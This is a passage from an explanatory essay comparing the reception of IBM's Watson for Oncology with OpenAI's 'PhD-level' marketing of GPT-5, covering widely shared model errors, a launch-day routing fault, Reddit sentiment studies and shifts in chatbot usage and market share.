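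These accounts all date from before the 2018 report, so they don't show how hospitals reacted to it. The available totals don't help much because they count different things. Scientific American reports that more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, while IBM's later figure of 230, quoted in Fortune, also includes hospitals using its genomics products.

### GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert"

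OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), begins by offering "expert-level intelligence" to everyone. Much later, in a passage about the model's conversational style, OpenAI says that using it should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence".

At a press briefing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student, and GPT-5 to "an expert in any topic" (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). Constellation Research quotes a stronger version from launch day, "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything" (*OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, 2025).

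The written announcement also included more measured claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web. On an internal test covering more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases. OpenAI also cautioned that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. People who saw only a headline might have expected GPT-5 to be an expert in everything, whereas reading the full announcement would have led them to expect uneven expertise.

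Unlike IBM's use of Memorial Sloan Kettering, the PhD comparison suggests expertise without naming anyone who trained or approved the model. A PhD is evidence of deep knowledge in one narrow field, but people also assume that anyone who has one can spell and do simple arithmetic. The comparison therefore encourages people to judge the model on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

### The errors that people shared

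Users quickly found easy tasks that GPT-5 got wrong. Sherwood News contrasted the claim of expertise with the model's trouble spelling "blueberry" and its listing of Indiana and Illinois among states with an R in their names. Quartz reported that the model labelled Oregon "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" on maps, and solved 5.9 = *x* + 5.11 incorrectly (the correct answer is 0.79). *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, described the model as impressively good at some things but absurdly bad at labelling pictures it had made.

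These mistakes are easy to check and make good jokes, whereas few people could recognise a subtle error in graduate-level chemistry, and fewer would share it. Some users also chose tasks that earlier models had failed. The shared examples are therefore a poor guide to GPT-5's overall accuracy, but they show which errors people thought discredited an expert. Quartz set the promise of "PhD-level intelligence" beside the misspelled map, so the label at least gave critics a standard to mock the model by.

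GPT-5 also performed worse than intended on its first day. ChatGPT used a router to send simple questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the router had broken for part of the day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds that the fast model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model. Some people who concluded that GPT-5's expertise was overrated may have accurately judged the system they used.

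Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025), however, found praise as well as criticism in the first 24 hours after the model's release.

### What users complained about

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and used a language model to classify the sentiment of posts that mentioned a single AI model. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. The negative share was already rising, but at its long-term rate it would have taken about 20 months to rise that much.

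The complaints that grew most were about lost features, forced upgrades, declining performance and inconsistent behaviour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it replaced GPT-4o and other older models, which many users wanted back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who felt they had lost a trusted colleague or the right to choose their own tools. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," a complaint that a more modest description of GPT-5 would not have addressed.

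Violated expectations were part of the reaction to GPT-5, but not all of those expectations came from the expert label. In *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025), the average sentiment of comments fell from 0.479 before GPT-5 to 0.435 afterwards. Across all the comments in the study, 2.23% explicitly mentioned a violated expectation. One of the most common phrases was "Used to work better", which compares a model with its past performance rather than its advertising.

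Other launches produced similar or larger reactions for different reasons. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found the biggest increase in posts about an "expectation gap" after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, having demonstrated voice and video features that most people couldn't yet use. Negative posts rose by 16 points after DeepSeek released its R1 model, largely because too many people tried to use it at once.

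### Ridicule and reduced use

People post about what seems new or upsetting, so a surge in complaints about a product does not necessarily mean that people have stopped using it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT rose steadily from May 2024, but it cites a usage study in which companionship and social-emotional issues accounted for only 1.9% of messages.

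OpenAI's early figures suggest that use grew during the backlash. Altman told reporters that revenue from the company's API, which lets developers build its models into their own software, roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Futurism quotes him as saying that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. Altman had an interest in presenting the launch favourably, but these claims are hard to reconcile with a mass departure of users.

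Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* used data from the analytics company Apptopia to show that the app's daily users levelled off in early September 2025, about a month after GPT-5 launched. People also opened the app less often and spent less time in it. However, daily users had also stopped growing for a month the previous winter, well before GPT-5.

TechRadar's *Google Gemini just saw a 46% spike in traffic* reports that ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic fell from 78% to 73.8% in the month to October 3, and suggests that the backlash probably helped Google. Gemini began with 9.1% of the traffic. If its visits grew by 46% while everyone else's stayed the same, ChatGPT's share would have fallen to about 74.9%. Gemini's growth alone could therefore account for about three of the four lost points, even if none of its new visitors had given up on ChatGPT.

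Many people use several chatbots, which makes lost trust even harder to detect. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two. Someone who no longer trusts ChatGPT with medical questions might ask Gemini instead and still open ChatGPT every day to write emails.

### Other explanations for changes in use

Both products gave people reasons to use them less that had little to do with claimed expertise:

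| Possible reason | Watson for Oncology | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | Unsafe and incorrect recommendations | Broken router and a weaker fast model |
| Cost | $200 to $1,000 per patient, sometimes with consulting fees | Free to try, but with usage limits |
| Fit with existing practice | American treatment preferences, poor links to medical records | Disrupted routines and the loss of older models |
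| Press attention | Critical investigations | Widely shared mistakes |
| Competing products | New health-care projects at Amazon, Google and other companies | Growth of Gemini and other chatbots |

Comparisons within each case help a little in judging the effect of the expert label. Hospitals in Denmark and Mongolia considered an IBM program with much the same credentials, but the Danish hospital abandoned it and the Mongolian one followed its advice almost completely. The difference probably had more to do with the specialists each hospital already employed, and how well the advice suited local practice, than with how IBM described the program.

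Like OpenAI, Elon Musk compared his chatbot with a PhD. A month before GPT-5's launch, he called the latest version of Grok "better than PhD level in everything", the BBC reported. In the year to early 2026, which included Musk's claim, Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to Fortune (2026). ChatGPT's daily users, by contrast, stalled after OpenAI made its similar claim.
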